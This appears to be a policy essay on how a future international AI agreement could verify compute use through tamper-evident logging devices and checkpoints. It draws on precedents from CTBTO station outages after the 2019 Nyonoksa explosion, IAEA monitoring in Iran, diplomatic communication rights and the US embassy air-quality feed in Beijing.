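The treaty has never entered into force, so the CTBTO is formally still a preparatory commission. The CTBTO's *The Commission's Global Communications Infrastructure IV* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers, describes a planned system of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. More than 290 of these facilities are already certified and operating. Most stations detect the shock of an explosion in the ground, the sea or the air. Another 80 are radionuclide stations, which detect radioactive particles and gases.

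Member states own the facilities and appoint the operators, which may be ministries, military branches, universities or companies. The CTBTO has no staff at the remote sites, so when communications equipment fails, it relies on a local contact. That person helps out of goodwill, may know little about the equipment and may have to travel to reach it.

The communications network connects 273 sites. At many of them, a small dish sends the data to a satellite, which relays it to a ground hub, and land lines carry it on to Vienna, as CTBTO explained when the network was new. *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System* (2007) also lists leased circuits and encrypted connections over the internet. In each of ten national sub-networks, a member state instead gathers the data from several stations at its own hub and then forwards it.

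| Route | What the host state can switch off |
|---|---|
| Satellite terminal | The station, its power supply and the terminal |
| Leased line or internet connection | All of these, and the domestic part of the line |
| National sub-network | All of these, and the hub that serves several stations |

A satellite terminal therefore avoids the host's cables, but the host can still interfere with it. The terminal may also need a licence, which the CTBTO had to apply for even in the United States (CTBTO, 2017).

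A station typically sends 2 to 150 kilobits per second. Together the stations send about 32 gigabytes a day, up from 9 gigabytes in 2008, when CTBTO's *Migration of Global Communications Infrastructure complete* reported the move to the network's second generation. Every link is meant to work more than 99.5% of the time, which allows less than 44 hours of downtime a year. The strictest targets for the stations are that 98% of the data arrives and 97% arrives within five minutes.

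The contract for the current, third-generation network ends on 30 June 2028, and the CTBTO wants all sites on the fourth generation by then. In *Challenges of building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world*, CTBTO staff members Mfondoum, Linn and Saifulin count more than 600 links in over 100 countries. They see low-orbit satellites and quantum-resistant encryption as opportunities for the new network.

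Radionuclide stations send their measurements by authenticated email, which normally means the email is digitally signed. The CTBTO lists its protocol for continuous data, such as seismic recordings, as having no authentication of its own. The organization issues certificates that tie public keys to their holders, and in April 2026 it invited bids to replace the system that issues them (*Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services*, 2026). Signatures keep an operator without the key from replacing an incriminating measurement, but the operator can still withhold it.

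### Thirteen days in August

The explosion happened at about 9 a.m. Moscow time on 8 August 2019, near the village of Nyonoksa on the White Sea. One seismic station and three infrasound stations in the CTBTO's network recorded it, according to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, but the Russian Defence Ministry said the level was normal. Krzyzaniak's (2019) timeline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* covers what followed.

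On 10 August the two radionuclide stations closest to the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting data. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the organization contacted the operators immediately (Gordon 2019, *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast*). The Russian authorities blamed technical problems. Also on 10 August, Russia's nuclear company Rosatom announced that five of its employees had died in a test involving "isotopic sources".

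On 13 August the stations at Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo stopped sending too. That left two of the seven still sending, both in the far east of the country.

The public heard nothing about the missing data until 18 August, when Zerbo acknowledged problems at two stations and published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive material. The press reported the Russian explanation, "communication and network issues", the same day. A CTBTO spokeswoman later added Bilibino and Zalesovo to the list. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) noted that nobody had mentioned Peleduy until 20 August, when Zerbo announced that it and Bilibino were working again.

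| Station | Silent from | Simulated arrival of the plume (UTC) | On 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, 12:00 | Silent |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, 12:00 | Silent |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, 18:00 | Probably silent |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15–18 August; outside the map | Sending again |
| Peleduy | 13 August | None listed | Sending again |

The entry for Zalesovo is uncertain because Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) reported that the station in Zalesovo's region had returned, but Zerbo's message named only Peleduy and Bilibino. Meduza also reported that Dubna and Kirov were still disconnected a day later.

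Russia may still have had a reason to hide the measurements after admitting the explosion and the release of radiation, because the mixture of isotopes in the air can show what kind of device produced them. American officials believed that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had exploded. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, quoted in The Moscow Times (2019), thought that Russia probably wanted to conceal the details of its propulsion system.

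### What Russia delivered and what it owed

When a link fails, a station stores its measurements and sends them once the link is back, which the CTBTO calls backfilling. Zerbo said that Peleduy and Bilibino were backfilling on 20 August, but he did not say this of Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo. RFE/RL reported that the CTBTO had no comment that day on the other two stations it had previously named, and Krzyzaniak's timeline, which runs until October, lists no further returns. It is therefore unclear whether Vienna ever received the missing measurements from Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo, the three stations where the simulation gave a definite arrival time.

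The Russian stations probably kept recording without passing on the results, according to Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cited in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019).

Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia did not have to send the stations' data because transmission was "strictly voluntary for any country" and the CTBTO's mandate did not cover the development of weapons (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*).

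His first argument had some legal basis. A CTBTO spokesperson told Bushuev and Lasica that the treaty was not yet binding because several countries had not ratified it. But Russia had an agreement with the CTBTO about the monitoring facilities, which the CTBTO says entered into force in December 2006. The CTBTO's 2025 notice also says that some operators work without pay because their country has an obligation as a signatory. That is hard to reconcile with "strictly voluntary", but the CTBTO did not press the point in public. Instead, Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation and support" of the Russian operators in a message that TASS published in full.

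He may have had little choice, since he needed those operators to get the stations working again. None of the reports mentions a penalty, and the cooperation continued. Russia later completed its 32 monitoring facilities, and CTBTO congratulated it. In April 2026, the Defence Ministry's monitoring service helped organise a course for station operators. CTBTO's *Technical Training for Russian-Speaking Station Operators of Radionuclide Monitoring Stations* gives the location as Dubna.

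An AI agreement could close both of Ryabkov's loopholes. It should require the host to send checkpoints from the day the logging device starts working, even if other parts of the agreement take years to enter into force. This requirement should also apply whatever the chips are doing. Otherwise, a host could declare a military computing job outside the agreement and withhold the checkpoints for those hours, and nobody abroad could tell whether the job was a forbidden training run.

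The agreement would also need a short deadline for repairs. For the fourth-generation network, the CTBTO proposes to give its contractor up to two weeks to respond to a fault at a remote site. That is reasonable for an island or a desert, but Peleduy and Bilibino were silent for only a week, which is within that limit. A data centre has engineers on site day and night, so a host would have trouble justifying more than a few hours. Contract penalties would not help much, because the CTBTO can impose them only on the company that runs the links, and that company cannot make a station's operator send data.

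### Could five stations have failed by chance?

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the same centre as Pellegrino, calculated the odds that the stations had failed by coincidence. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports that it was extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiological accident. Pollack does not give the calculated odds or the failure rates behind them.

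An example with invented rates shows how such a calculation works. Suppose each of the seven stations has one long outage a year, at a random time. The chance that a given station's outage starts within a particular four-day period, such as 10 to 13 August, is *p* = 4/365, or about 1.1%. If the stations fail independently, the chance that at least five of them do so in that period is roughly

21 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)²

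where 21 is the number of ways to choose five stations out of seven. This comes to about 1 in 300 million. The result depends heavily on the failure rate, however. If each station failed once a month, the chance would be about 1 in 1,400.

Independence is an even bigger assumption. The Defence Ministry ran all seven stations, so they might have shared a maintenance team, a software update or a national hub. If a shared fault silenced at least five of them once every ten years, the chance of it starting in a particular four-day period would be about 1 in 900, far higher than the chance of five separate faults at the yearly rate. A calculation that assumes independence can rule out a coincidence of separate faults, but it can't distinguish a broken hub from an order to stop sending, because both would affect several stations together.

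William Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, made a similar argument without the arithmetic. He told AP that a power cut or other failure could knock out one site, but was a less likely explanation when several went down. This reasoning holds for local power cuts but is less convincing for a fault in equipment that the sites share.

The return of the data also doesn't show whether an outage was deliberate. *Station and NDC Infrastructure Resilience Optimisation* (2021), a conference presentation, describes many cases in which a station stopped sending data while its link to Vienna was working, then backfilled the data later. Something between the instruments and the link had failed temporarily. Staff in Vienna would see much the same thing if an operator unplugged a cable for a week.

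The timing is better evidence. A shared fault might explain why five stations failed together, but not why they failed that week. Suppose someone had estimated beforehand that Russia had only a one in ten chance of silencing its stations after such an accident. That would still be about 90 times the 1 in 900 chance of a shared fault in those four days, so deliberate silence would be the better explanation. If shared faults happened every year, the ratio would drop to about nine.

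A single fault would also have to have silenced stations in two stages, three days apart, without affecting the two in the far east. Dubna and Kirov went silent at about the time the plume would have reached the first of them, and Zalesovo went silent on the day the plume was due there. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who works closely with the CTBTO, told Bushuev and Lasica that this pattern could indicate a deliberate shutdown. Bilibino fits this pattern less well because it was far from the accident and outside the area the simulation mapped. On balance, a deliberate shutdown is the most likely explanation, but nobody has proved it publicly.

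### What the silence gave away

The stations' silence drew attention to the accident. Jeffrey Lewis, another researcher at the Middlebury Institute, wrote on Twitter that making guilty parties act guilty is an underrated part of verification. He also told Reuters, in a story carried by The Fiji Times, that the international network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

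Instruments elsewhere had recorded the explosion, but stations outside Russia had less chance of detecting the isotopes because the plume travelled almost entirely over Russia in the first days. A Norwegian station found radioactive iodine, but it does so six to eight times a year and could not link this sample to the accident. The first detailed list of isotopes came from Russia's own weather service on 26 August. It showed that nuclear fission had taken place, but Pollack thought it revealed little else about the engine.

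Outsiders would have even less evidence about a data centre. A training run does not release a plume that drifts across the border, so the monitoring side might have only satellite images and estimates of power use to compare with a missing checkpoint. The silence at Dubna looked incriminating because everyone knew when the explosion had happened. A secret training run could start on any day, so the monitoring side would not know which hours to suspect, and a ten-day outage might look no more suspicious than any other of that length.

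### Why a late checkpoint is still useful

A host that withholds radiation measurements can choose which ones to release later, because each day's measurement from a radionuclide station can be used without the others. An operator could resend nine of ten days' measurements and say that a disk error had destroyed the tenth, and the signatures on the other nine would still be valid.

In a tamper-evident log, by contrast, the first checkpoint to get through after an outage covers all the entries before it. If the host state cut a logging device's connection for ten days, the device would sign 240 checkpoints, but the monitoring side would need only the last one and a consistency proof. The host could let out all of those commitments or none of them, and to let out none it would have to block every later checkpoint permanently.

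A logging device also needs very little capacity to catch up. In a log with up to a year of hourly entries, the checkpoint and the proof together take at most 688 bytes, so the device could catch up in a single short contact over any open route. At the usual data rates, a test-ban station cut off for ten days would have between about 216 megabytes and 16 gigabytes to resend, and the CTBTO has to plan for backfilled data crowding out live measurements.

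Once analysts in Vienna have a measurement from Dubna, they can look for isotopes in it without asking Russia for anything more. A checkpoint, however, does not contain the evidence. A late one only prevents the host from changing the log entries, which are still in the data centre. The monitoring side has to ask to see them, and the host can refuse or say that it has lost them.

The commitment also depends on the device having written and signed the entries at the time. A host state with the signing key could rewrite all ten days before restoring the connection. Witnesses' cosignatures from the tenth day would show that the log existed by then, but not that the device wrote the second day's entries on the second day. The same doubt applies to backfilled radiation data if the operator can use the station's key.

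With the key safe inside a sealed device, the host's simplest option is to cut the power, so that there are no entries to commit to. The host could then blame the gap in the log on the electricity supply. Many test-ban stations have batteries or generators because their local supply is unreliable, and a logging device could have a battery for the same reason. The device could then keep writing hourly entries during a power cut, and a host that wanted a gap would have to damage it, leaving traces for an inspector to find.

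## Recordings kept in Iran and media carried by inspectors

In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the recordings from many of its surveillance cameras. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The memory cards stayed in Iran, and the IAEA hoped to use them later to fill the gap in its knowledge. Four years later it reported that it would never be able to restore much of the lost knowledge.

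Inspectors can also carry data out of a country themselves. This works well for a checkpoint but poorly for camera footage.

### How the Agency gets its data

The IAEA began testing remote monitoring in the 1990s, over telephone lines and the internet. In an early satellite trial described by the IAEA, cameras at a nuclear power plant in Slovakia took a picture every five minutes. The equipment encrypted and authenticated the pictures, and computers in Vienna downloaded them daily. Before the trial, inspectors had travelled to the plant every three months to collect pictures. Massimo Aparo, an IAEA official, said one advantage of satellites was that the Agency did not have to rely on the country's own infrastructure.

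Where a state does not allow transmission, the recordings stay on site until an inspector comes. The IAEA seals the storage media so that it can tell whether anyone has opened them. Its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2021) describes the standard practice of servicing equipment at least every three months if it does not regularly send data to Vienna.

### What Article 14 promises

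The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), is the IAEA's standard text for agreements that give its inspectors wider access. Under Article 14, a state must "permit and protect free communications" between inspectors and the Agency's offices, explicitly including data that cameras and measuring devices send with nobody present. The Agency may also use satellites and other international systems that are not in use in the country. An AI agreement could copy most of this for its logging devices.

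The article still gives the state some room to delay or object. The Agency must exercise its right to use satellites "in consultation with" the state, and the article sets no deadline for that consultation. Transmissions must also take due account of commercial or design information that the state regards as particularly sensitive, so the state's own opinion of what is sensitive carries weight. A checkpoint in a fixed format would give the state less to object to than a photograph of a machine room.

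Either the state or the Agency can ask to settle the details of transmission in a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements. Article 13 gives them 90 days to agree and lets the Agency apply the protocol's measures in the meantime. A state therefore can't use an unfinished document as a reason to delay those measures, although the Agency still needs the state's cooperation to install an antenna.

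None of this binds a state that has not brought the protocol into force. At the end of 2025, 144 states had done so and another 12 had only signed it, including Iran, which signed in December 2003. States with nuclear weapons can also choose which of the protocol's measures they accept. The United States and China, which both have protocols in force, could expect the same freedom in an AI agreement, so the clause on communications should not be optional.

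### Cameras that ran without an audience

Iran had applied the protocol provisionally as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, the Agency and Iran had reached a temporary understanding that let some monitoring continue for up to three months. The equipment kept recording, but the Agency could not see what it recorded.

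In May the two sides agreed to keep the equipment running and store the data for another month. Iran then wrote that it had not extended the original understanding but would refrain from erasing the recordings for up to a month. After 24 June it did not reply to the Agency's questions about what would happen next. The Agency had only "informal indications" from Iranian authorities that its cameras were still working.

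The three-month limit for servicing ran out around 24 August. On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and replace the storage media. The old media would remain in Iran under two seals, one from the Agency and one from Iran's atomic energy organisation, so neither side could open them without the other finding out. Inspectors did the work on 20–22 September, according to an IAEA update of 26 September. That was almost four months after the Agency last had access to the equipment.

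The arrangement did not cover everything in practice. At Karaj, near Tehran, four cameras had monitored a workshop that made centrifuge parts. Iran removed them after an incident there on 23 June, which it blamed on Israeli sabotage. On 4 September it showed the cameras to inspectors. One was wrecked, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered storage media from three cameras and sealed them without examining them, but the wrecked camera's memory and recording unit were missing.

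*UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (Khera, 2021) reported that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had "doubts" that the camera memory had vanished in the attack. An unnamed Iranian official replied that the sabotage had destroyed it, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. Either could be right, and nothing outside Iran could show which.

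Iran turned back inspectors who tried to install new cameras at Karaj once in September and twice in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021). In December it agreed to admit the cameras once its security and judicial officials had examined a sample in the inspectors' presence (IAEA note, 15 December). A host state would probably demand a similar examination before it let a foreign logging device into a data centre. It would be better to agree on the terms before the first device arrives, so that the host cannot demand a new examination after every fault.

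### The removal of the cameras and the bombing

World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that Iran decided in June 2022 to remove 27 cameras and a system that monitored enrichment continuously. IAEA inspectors themselves took down the cameras at a Tehran research centre and two workshops in Isfahan. They left the cameras and data there under IAEA seal, according to Murphy (2022). According to the Arms Control Association, Grossi warned that the damage would become critical within three to four weeks.

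He was worried about what the Agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what a country has made and where it has gone. A later count cannot replace that record. If inspectors return after a year and find 1,000 centrifuges in a workshop, they cannot tell whether the workshop made 1,000 or made 1,500 and sent 500 elsewhere.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists a building at the Tehran research centre and a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan among the places hit. If the sealed recordings from 2022 were still at those sites, they were exposed to the attacks, and the seals, which can reveal that a box has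 been opened, would not have protected what was inside.

Inspectors returned for a while. An agreement in Cairo in September 2025 set procedures for inspections. Grossi said in IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* that by November Iran had let the Agency into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. On 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The Agency stopped its work again when the United States and Israel launched new attacks on 28 February 2026. IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), records one inspection since then, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

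Inspectors went back to Bushehr in September, but at the end of 2026 they still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

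| Subject | Last checked | What the Agency has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 | It cannot restore its knowledge of production and stocks |
| Heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | The same |
| Enriched uranium | June 2025 | It does not know the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Never | It does not know the exact location or whether there is nuclear material inside |

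The war explains the last two rows. The first two date from when inspectors were still visiting Iran and the Agency's own cameras were running.

### What hashes abroad would have added

If the cameras had written each picture to a tamper-evident log and sent out hourly checkpoints, the Agency would have known in the summer of 2021 whether its cameras were working, without depending on informal hints. At Karaj, the last checkpoint would have shown how long the wrecked camera kept recording. The Agency could also have tested whether any memory card Iran later produced held the original pictures.

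But a checkpoint could not have restored the pictures, so an AI agreement should require the host to keep a second copy of each log at another site. Both copies would still be in the country, and a single fire or bomb would be less likely to destroy them both.

It is also uncertain whether Iran would have let the checkpoints out. From February 2021 it withheld the data recorded by the Agency's electronic seals as well as the camera footage, even though a seal's record of when it was opened is short and reveals little about a centrifuge. Iran was withdrawing cooperation as a whole in a dispute over the nuclear deal, and how much each device disclosed seems to have made no difference. A host state in a similar dispute might cut off 208-byte checkpoints too, however harmless they were.

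### When the state stops the carrier

An inspector can carry a checkpoint past a blocked network, but she has to be able to enter and leave the country. In late October 2019, Iran temporarily prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving. Diplomats told NDTV that Iran had taken her travel documents, and two of them said it had briefly held her. Iran said that a security machine had sounded an alarm at the Natanz enrichment site and that staff had refused her entry. The IAEA disagreed with that account, according to the International Crisis Group. AFP's *Iran's treatment of nuclear inspector 'not acceptable'* (2019) reported that Iran also cancelled her accreditation.

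Two years later the Agency complained that Iranian guards were still subjecting inspectors to "excessively invasive physical searches", as quoted in Israel Hayom's *International nuclear watchdog says Iranian lack of cooperation seriously affecting activity* (2021). In such a search, an inspector might lose anything carried on paper or on a disc.

A state can also legally keep an inspector out. Under Article 11 of the Model Additional Protocol, it has three months to reject any inspector the Agency proposes, and it can ask for the withdrawal of one it has already accepted. Article 12 gives it a month to issue a visa, which must allow repeated entry and stay valid for at least a year. The monitoring side would therefore need a pool of accredited inspectors who already have visas, so that losing one would not cancel a visit.

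### Reading a checkpoint from the device

A visit to the data centre could go as follows:

1. Before she leaves, the inspector prints the latest checkpoint that the monitoring side has received, along with its cosignatures and a random number that nobody in the host state has seen.
2. At the data centre she examines the seals on the logging device. She then has it display the root hash for the same log size and compares it with her printout. This is the round-trip check on witness signatures, done by hand.
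3. She enters the random number for the device to sign with its newest checkpoint, which rules out a replay.
4. She copies the newest checkpoint onto paper or a write-once disc and gives the host a duplicate.
5. Back home, the monitoring side compares her copy with what the witnesses abroad hold for that hour.

The comparison in the second step covers the period since the last visit except the most recent few hours or days, which her printout is too old to include. The fifth step covers those.

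A write-once disc is better than a USB stick. A stick contains a small processor that could carry malicious software in either direction, and somebody could change its contents at the airport. The host can read the whole disc before the inspector leaves and can later use its duplicate to prove what she took.

Getting the cosignatures into the device requires more caution because the host will not want a foreign disc near its machines. A printed QR code would be enough. The largest standard size holds 2,953 bytes, so a checkpoint with seven Ed25519 cosignatures, at 1,132 bytes, fits in one code. With quantum-resistant signatures, the checkpoint would need nine codes. The host can scan the same sheets first to check that they contain nothing else.

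### A hash fits in a person's memory

A root hash is usually written as 64 characters, using digits and the letters a to f. An inspector can copy that by hand in a few minutes or read it over the telephone in about one. She could also turn it into ordinary words from a list of 2,048. Each word stands for 11 bits, so 24 words hold the 256 bits of the hash and leave 8 bits to catch mistakes. Bitcoin owners back up their keys in much the same way, and some memorise the words, so a search at the airport can't take them away.

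Camera footage has no such short form. A camera that takes one picture every five minutes takes 25,920 pictures in 90 days. If each is 100 kilobytes, the total is 2.6 gigabytes, which can leave only on a physical medium or over a working data link. The pictures also show the inside of the plant, so the state has a reason to keep them in the country. A hash of all the pictures is still only 64 characters long and doesn't reveal what is in them.

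She has to remember all 64 characters, because a host with the signing key could prepare two logs whose root hashes start with the same characters. To match the first 16, it would need to try about four billion variants of each log, which takes a modern graphics card minutes at most. No computer could match all 64.

A memorised hash also lacks the device's signature. This does not matter if the hash matches what the witnesses hold, since they have the signed version. If it differs, the monitoring side knows that something is wrong, but the host can say the inspector misremembered it, and she would need the signature to prove otherwise. The size, root hash and Ed25519 signature together come to 76 words, more than most people would want to memorise, and an ML-DSA-44 signature alone takes 1,760. Inspectors should therefore carry signatures on paper or a disc, and memorise the hash in case the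 host confiscates them.

A state that controls the telephone exchange can cut the inspector's call, or replace her with software that imitates her voice and reads out a false hash. The trick would go undetected until she returned in person.

### How long a false log can last

Suppose the host state has stolen the logging device's key and sends a false log abroad while the sealed device keeps the true one. An inspector will discover the fraud on the next visit by comparing the two logs. A host that knows the schedule will start just after a visit, so the fraud can go undetected for the whole interval between visits. The table shows how far a secret 60-day training run would have got by the next visit, and how many visits 20 data centres would need.

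| Visits | Longest time unnoticed | Hourly checkpoints falsified | Progress of the training run | Visits per year for 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7 days | 168 | 12% | 1,040 |
| Monthly | 30 days | 720 | 50% | 240 |
| Quarterly | 91 days | 2,184 | Finished 31 days earlier | 80 |

Nuclear inspections offer precedents for quarterly, monthly and daily access. Inspectors visit the Bushehr reactor every quarter. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium because it is close to weapons material. Until February 2021, Iran allowed daily access on request to its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. For a data centre, monthly visits look like a reasonable minimum if the runs that matter last about two months. With quarterly visits, inspectors would get proof of a violation only after the model was finished, when somebody could already have copied it.

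The interval between inspections determines how late a deception is discovered. The host cannot avoid discovery by stopping early, because the witnesses still hold the false checkpoints. A deception that lasted only three days leaves the next inspector the same evidence as one that lasted three months. An ordinary inspection would miss a deception that had already ended, since someone who walks through a machine room sees only what the chips are doing that day.

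For the same reason, surprise visits help less here than usual. They normally keep a host from removing evidence before the inspector comes, but this host can't remove any without breaking into the sealed device. If the monitoring side picked a random day in each 30-day month, the gap between visits would still average 30 days but could be anywhere from 1 to 59, so the host could no longer count on a full month between visits.

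All these figures assume that the inspector arrives on time. In 2021 Iran stretched a three-month servicing interval to nearly four months, and it refused three visits in a row at Karaj. A host that needs two more weeks to finish a secret run has a strong reason to delay the inspector, for example by finding a fault in a visa. The agreement should set a grace period of a few days and then treat a refused visit like a missing checkpoint. The monitoring side would then at least know the hour from which the log was unconfirmed.

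If the network is blocked altogether, monitoring has to rely more on visits. With monthly visits, an entry written just after the inspector leaves stays in the country for 30 days, and its cosignature cannot come back until the following visit, on day 60. With quarterly visits, the cosignature takes about six months. A host with the signing key and access to the log could rewrite everything written since the last visit.

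Frequent visits are expensive. In 2021 the IAEA put the inspector costs of verifying Iran's commitments under the nuclear deal at €2.2 million a year, although those inspectors did much more than collect recordings. An inspector who lived near the data centre could read the device every day without flying in. She would still need to send 64 characters home in a way that the host could not block or forge, such as by diplomatic bag.

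## Embassy links and the diplomatic bag

International law protects an embassy's messages home better than almost any other traffic out of a country. Customs officers may not open a diplomatic bag, whatever they suspect is inside. A checkpoint could leave the country in a diplomatic bag, but it would first have to reach the embassy over roads or cables that the host state controls.

### What Articles 27 and 41 require

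Almost every state has joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. Its Article 27 requires the host state to "permit and protect free communication" by an embassy for all official purposes. Article 14 of the Additional Protocol later used the same words for nuclear inspectors. The embassy may write in code and send couriers, whom the host may not arrest. The diplomatic bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, but the Convention sets no limit on its size or weight.

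Before 1961, a host state could challenge a suspicious bag, and the sender then had to take it back unopened or let officials of both states inspect it. According to Denza's *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, the drafters of the Convention abolished the right to challenge after a long argument.

Embassies have a weaker right to use radio because they need the host's consent to install a wireless transmitter. Denza calls this probably the most controversial issue at the 1961 conference. Only technologically advanced states had these transmitters, and the others worried about propaganda broadcasts from buildings they could not enter. A committee voted to make embassies follow local law on using transmitters as well, but the conference dropped that wording because it might have implied a right to inspect them.

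Article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host's laws, stay out of its internal affairs and use the embassy only for purposes compatible with its functions. Those functions include reporting on conditions in the country by "all lawful means", and a host could argue that collecting records from a data centre goes beyond that. But Article 41 recognises functions that the two states have added by special agreement, so an AI agreement should state that each party's embassy may receive checkpoints and send them home.

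### How an agency's rights compare

An international agency has no embassy, so it needs a separate treaty to get similar rights. For the IAEA, this is the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959). It forbids censorship of the Agency's official communications and gives its couriers and sealed bags the same immunity as diplomatic ones. It binds only the states that have accepted it, and it allows "appropriate security precautions" that the state and the Agency agree on. The UN's immunities convention, in the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1950), grants the same rights without mentioning such precautions.

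Chemical weapons inspectors have better terms than diplomats. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they may contact their headquarters at any time during a visit, using their own approved equipment. Their duty to stay out of the state's internal affairs applies only as far as their inspection mandate allows. An AI agreement could copy both rules, and the second would answer most arguments based on Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

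An agency still lacks the embassy's main protection, the threat of retaliation. Denza attributes much of the Convention's success to every state having diplomats abroad who could suffer if it broke the rules at home. A host that opens another state's bag can expect interference with its own. An agency receives no ambassadors or diplomatic bags, so its member states would have to retaliate on its behalf.

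### The air monitor at the US embassy in Beijing

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing installed a monitor for PM2.5, airborne particles small enough to enter the bloodstream, and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. Readings appeared about fifteen minutes after the hour, according to *Air Pollution in Major Chinese Cities*. Like a checkpoint, each reading was a very small piece of data that an outside party published on a schedule and the host government disliked.

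In 2009 a Chinese official asked the Americans to stop publishing the embassy's air quality data, warning of "social consequences", according to a leaked cable cited in *Air Quality App Stops Providing Data From U.S. Embassy* (2014). The Americans continued, and the objection became public on 5 June 2012, when Wu Xiaoqing, a vice-minister for environmental protection, said that diplomats had a duty to respect local laws and not to interfere in domestic affairs. He argued, in remarks quoted by China Daily (2012), that monitoring the air and publishing the results was the government's responsibility.

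Chinese regulations gave him some support. Rules from 1983 banned publishing unreleased monitoring data without permission, and a draft revision would have required foreigners to get permission before taking measurements for research. *State Monopoly of Environmental Quality Monitoring and Reporting* (2012), from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes both, and the American reply that the readings did not violate the Vienna Convention. *US won't stop tweeting China air quality readings* (2012) reported that the US government said it would continue posting them.

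The foreign ministry took a narrower position than Wu. Its spokesman said that collecting air data for an embassy's own staff was the embassy's business, but that China objected to publishing the data (Olesen, 2012, *China tells US to stop reporting Beijing's bad air*). By that reasoning, an embassy that sent a checkpoint only to its own government would have a stronger case than one that published it locally. That government could then publish the checkpoint from abroad.

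The dispute that day was about labels more than numbers. The embassy reported 47 micrograms per cubic metre and called it "unhealthy for sensitive groups". Beijing's own stations reported between 51 and 79, with the label "good".

Beijing had already started to release its own PM2.5 readings earlier in 2012, after residents used the American ones to press for more openness. A national real-time system followed in January 2013, and *Directional dependence between major cities in China based on copula regression* notes that its 2014 version covered 945 sites in 190 cities. Severe smog in January 2013 also increased the pressure, so the embassy was not the only cause.

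Researchers used the embassy's readings to test the official ones. Stoerk (2015), in *Statistical corruption in Beijing’s air quality data has likely ended in 2012*, found suspiciously many official readings just below the limit for a "Blue Sky Day" and too few just above it, while the embassy's data had no such pattern. From 2013 the official figures looked normal. However, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared hourly readings from five cities between 2015 and 2017 and found that government stations systematically under-reported pollution when the air was bad. The findings may be compatible, because Stoerk looked for unnatural patterns in the digits of one city's data, and a station that reads too low at the worst hours would not necessarily produce such patterns.

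The Chinese government never stopped the US embassy's air quality readings from leaving the country, but it could limit who saw them at home. It had blocked Twitter since 2009, so residents relied on other companies' apps to see the readings (UPI's *China warns on embassy air quality reports* (2012)). When world leaders met in Beijing in November 2014, officials told apps and websites to drop the readings (BBC's *China blocks US air pollution data as Apec leaders meet* (2014)). Inquirer's *Beijing smog back, spoils ‘Apec blue’; sensors censored* reports that people outside China could still read them on Twitter. A host state could likewise limit who sees cosigned checkpoints sent back into the country.

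The US government itself stopped the feed on 4 March 2025, when the State Department told its embassies to stop publishing. The last Beijing reading dates from that day. A spokesman said the monitors were still running but a lack of funds had forced the department to turn off the network behind them. A former official called the cost "trivial" in CBS News' *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels staff and families relied on*. Beijing lost its only public, independent check on the official figures, according to CREA's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*.

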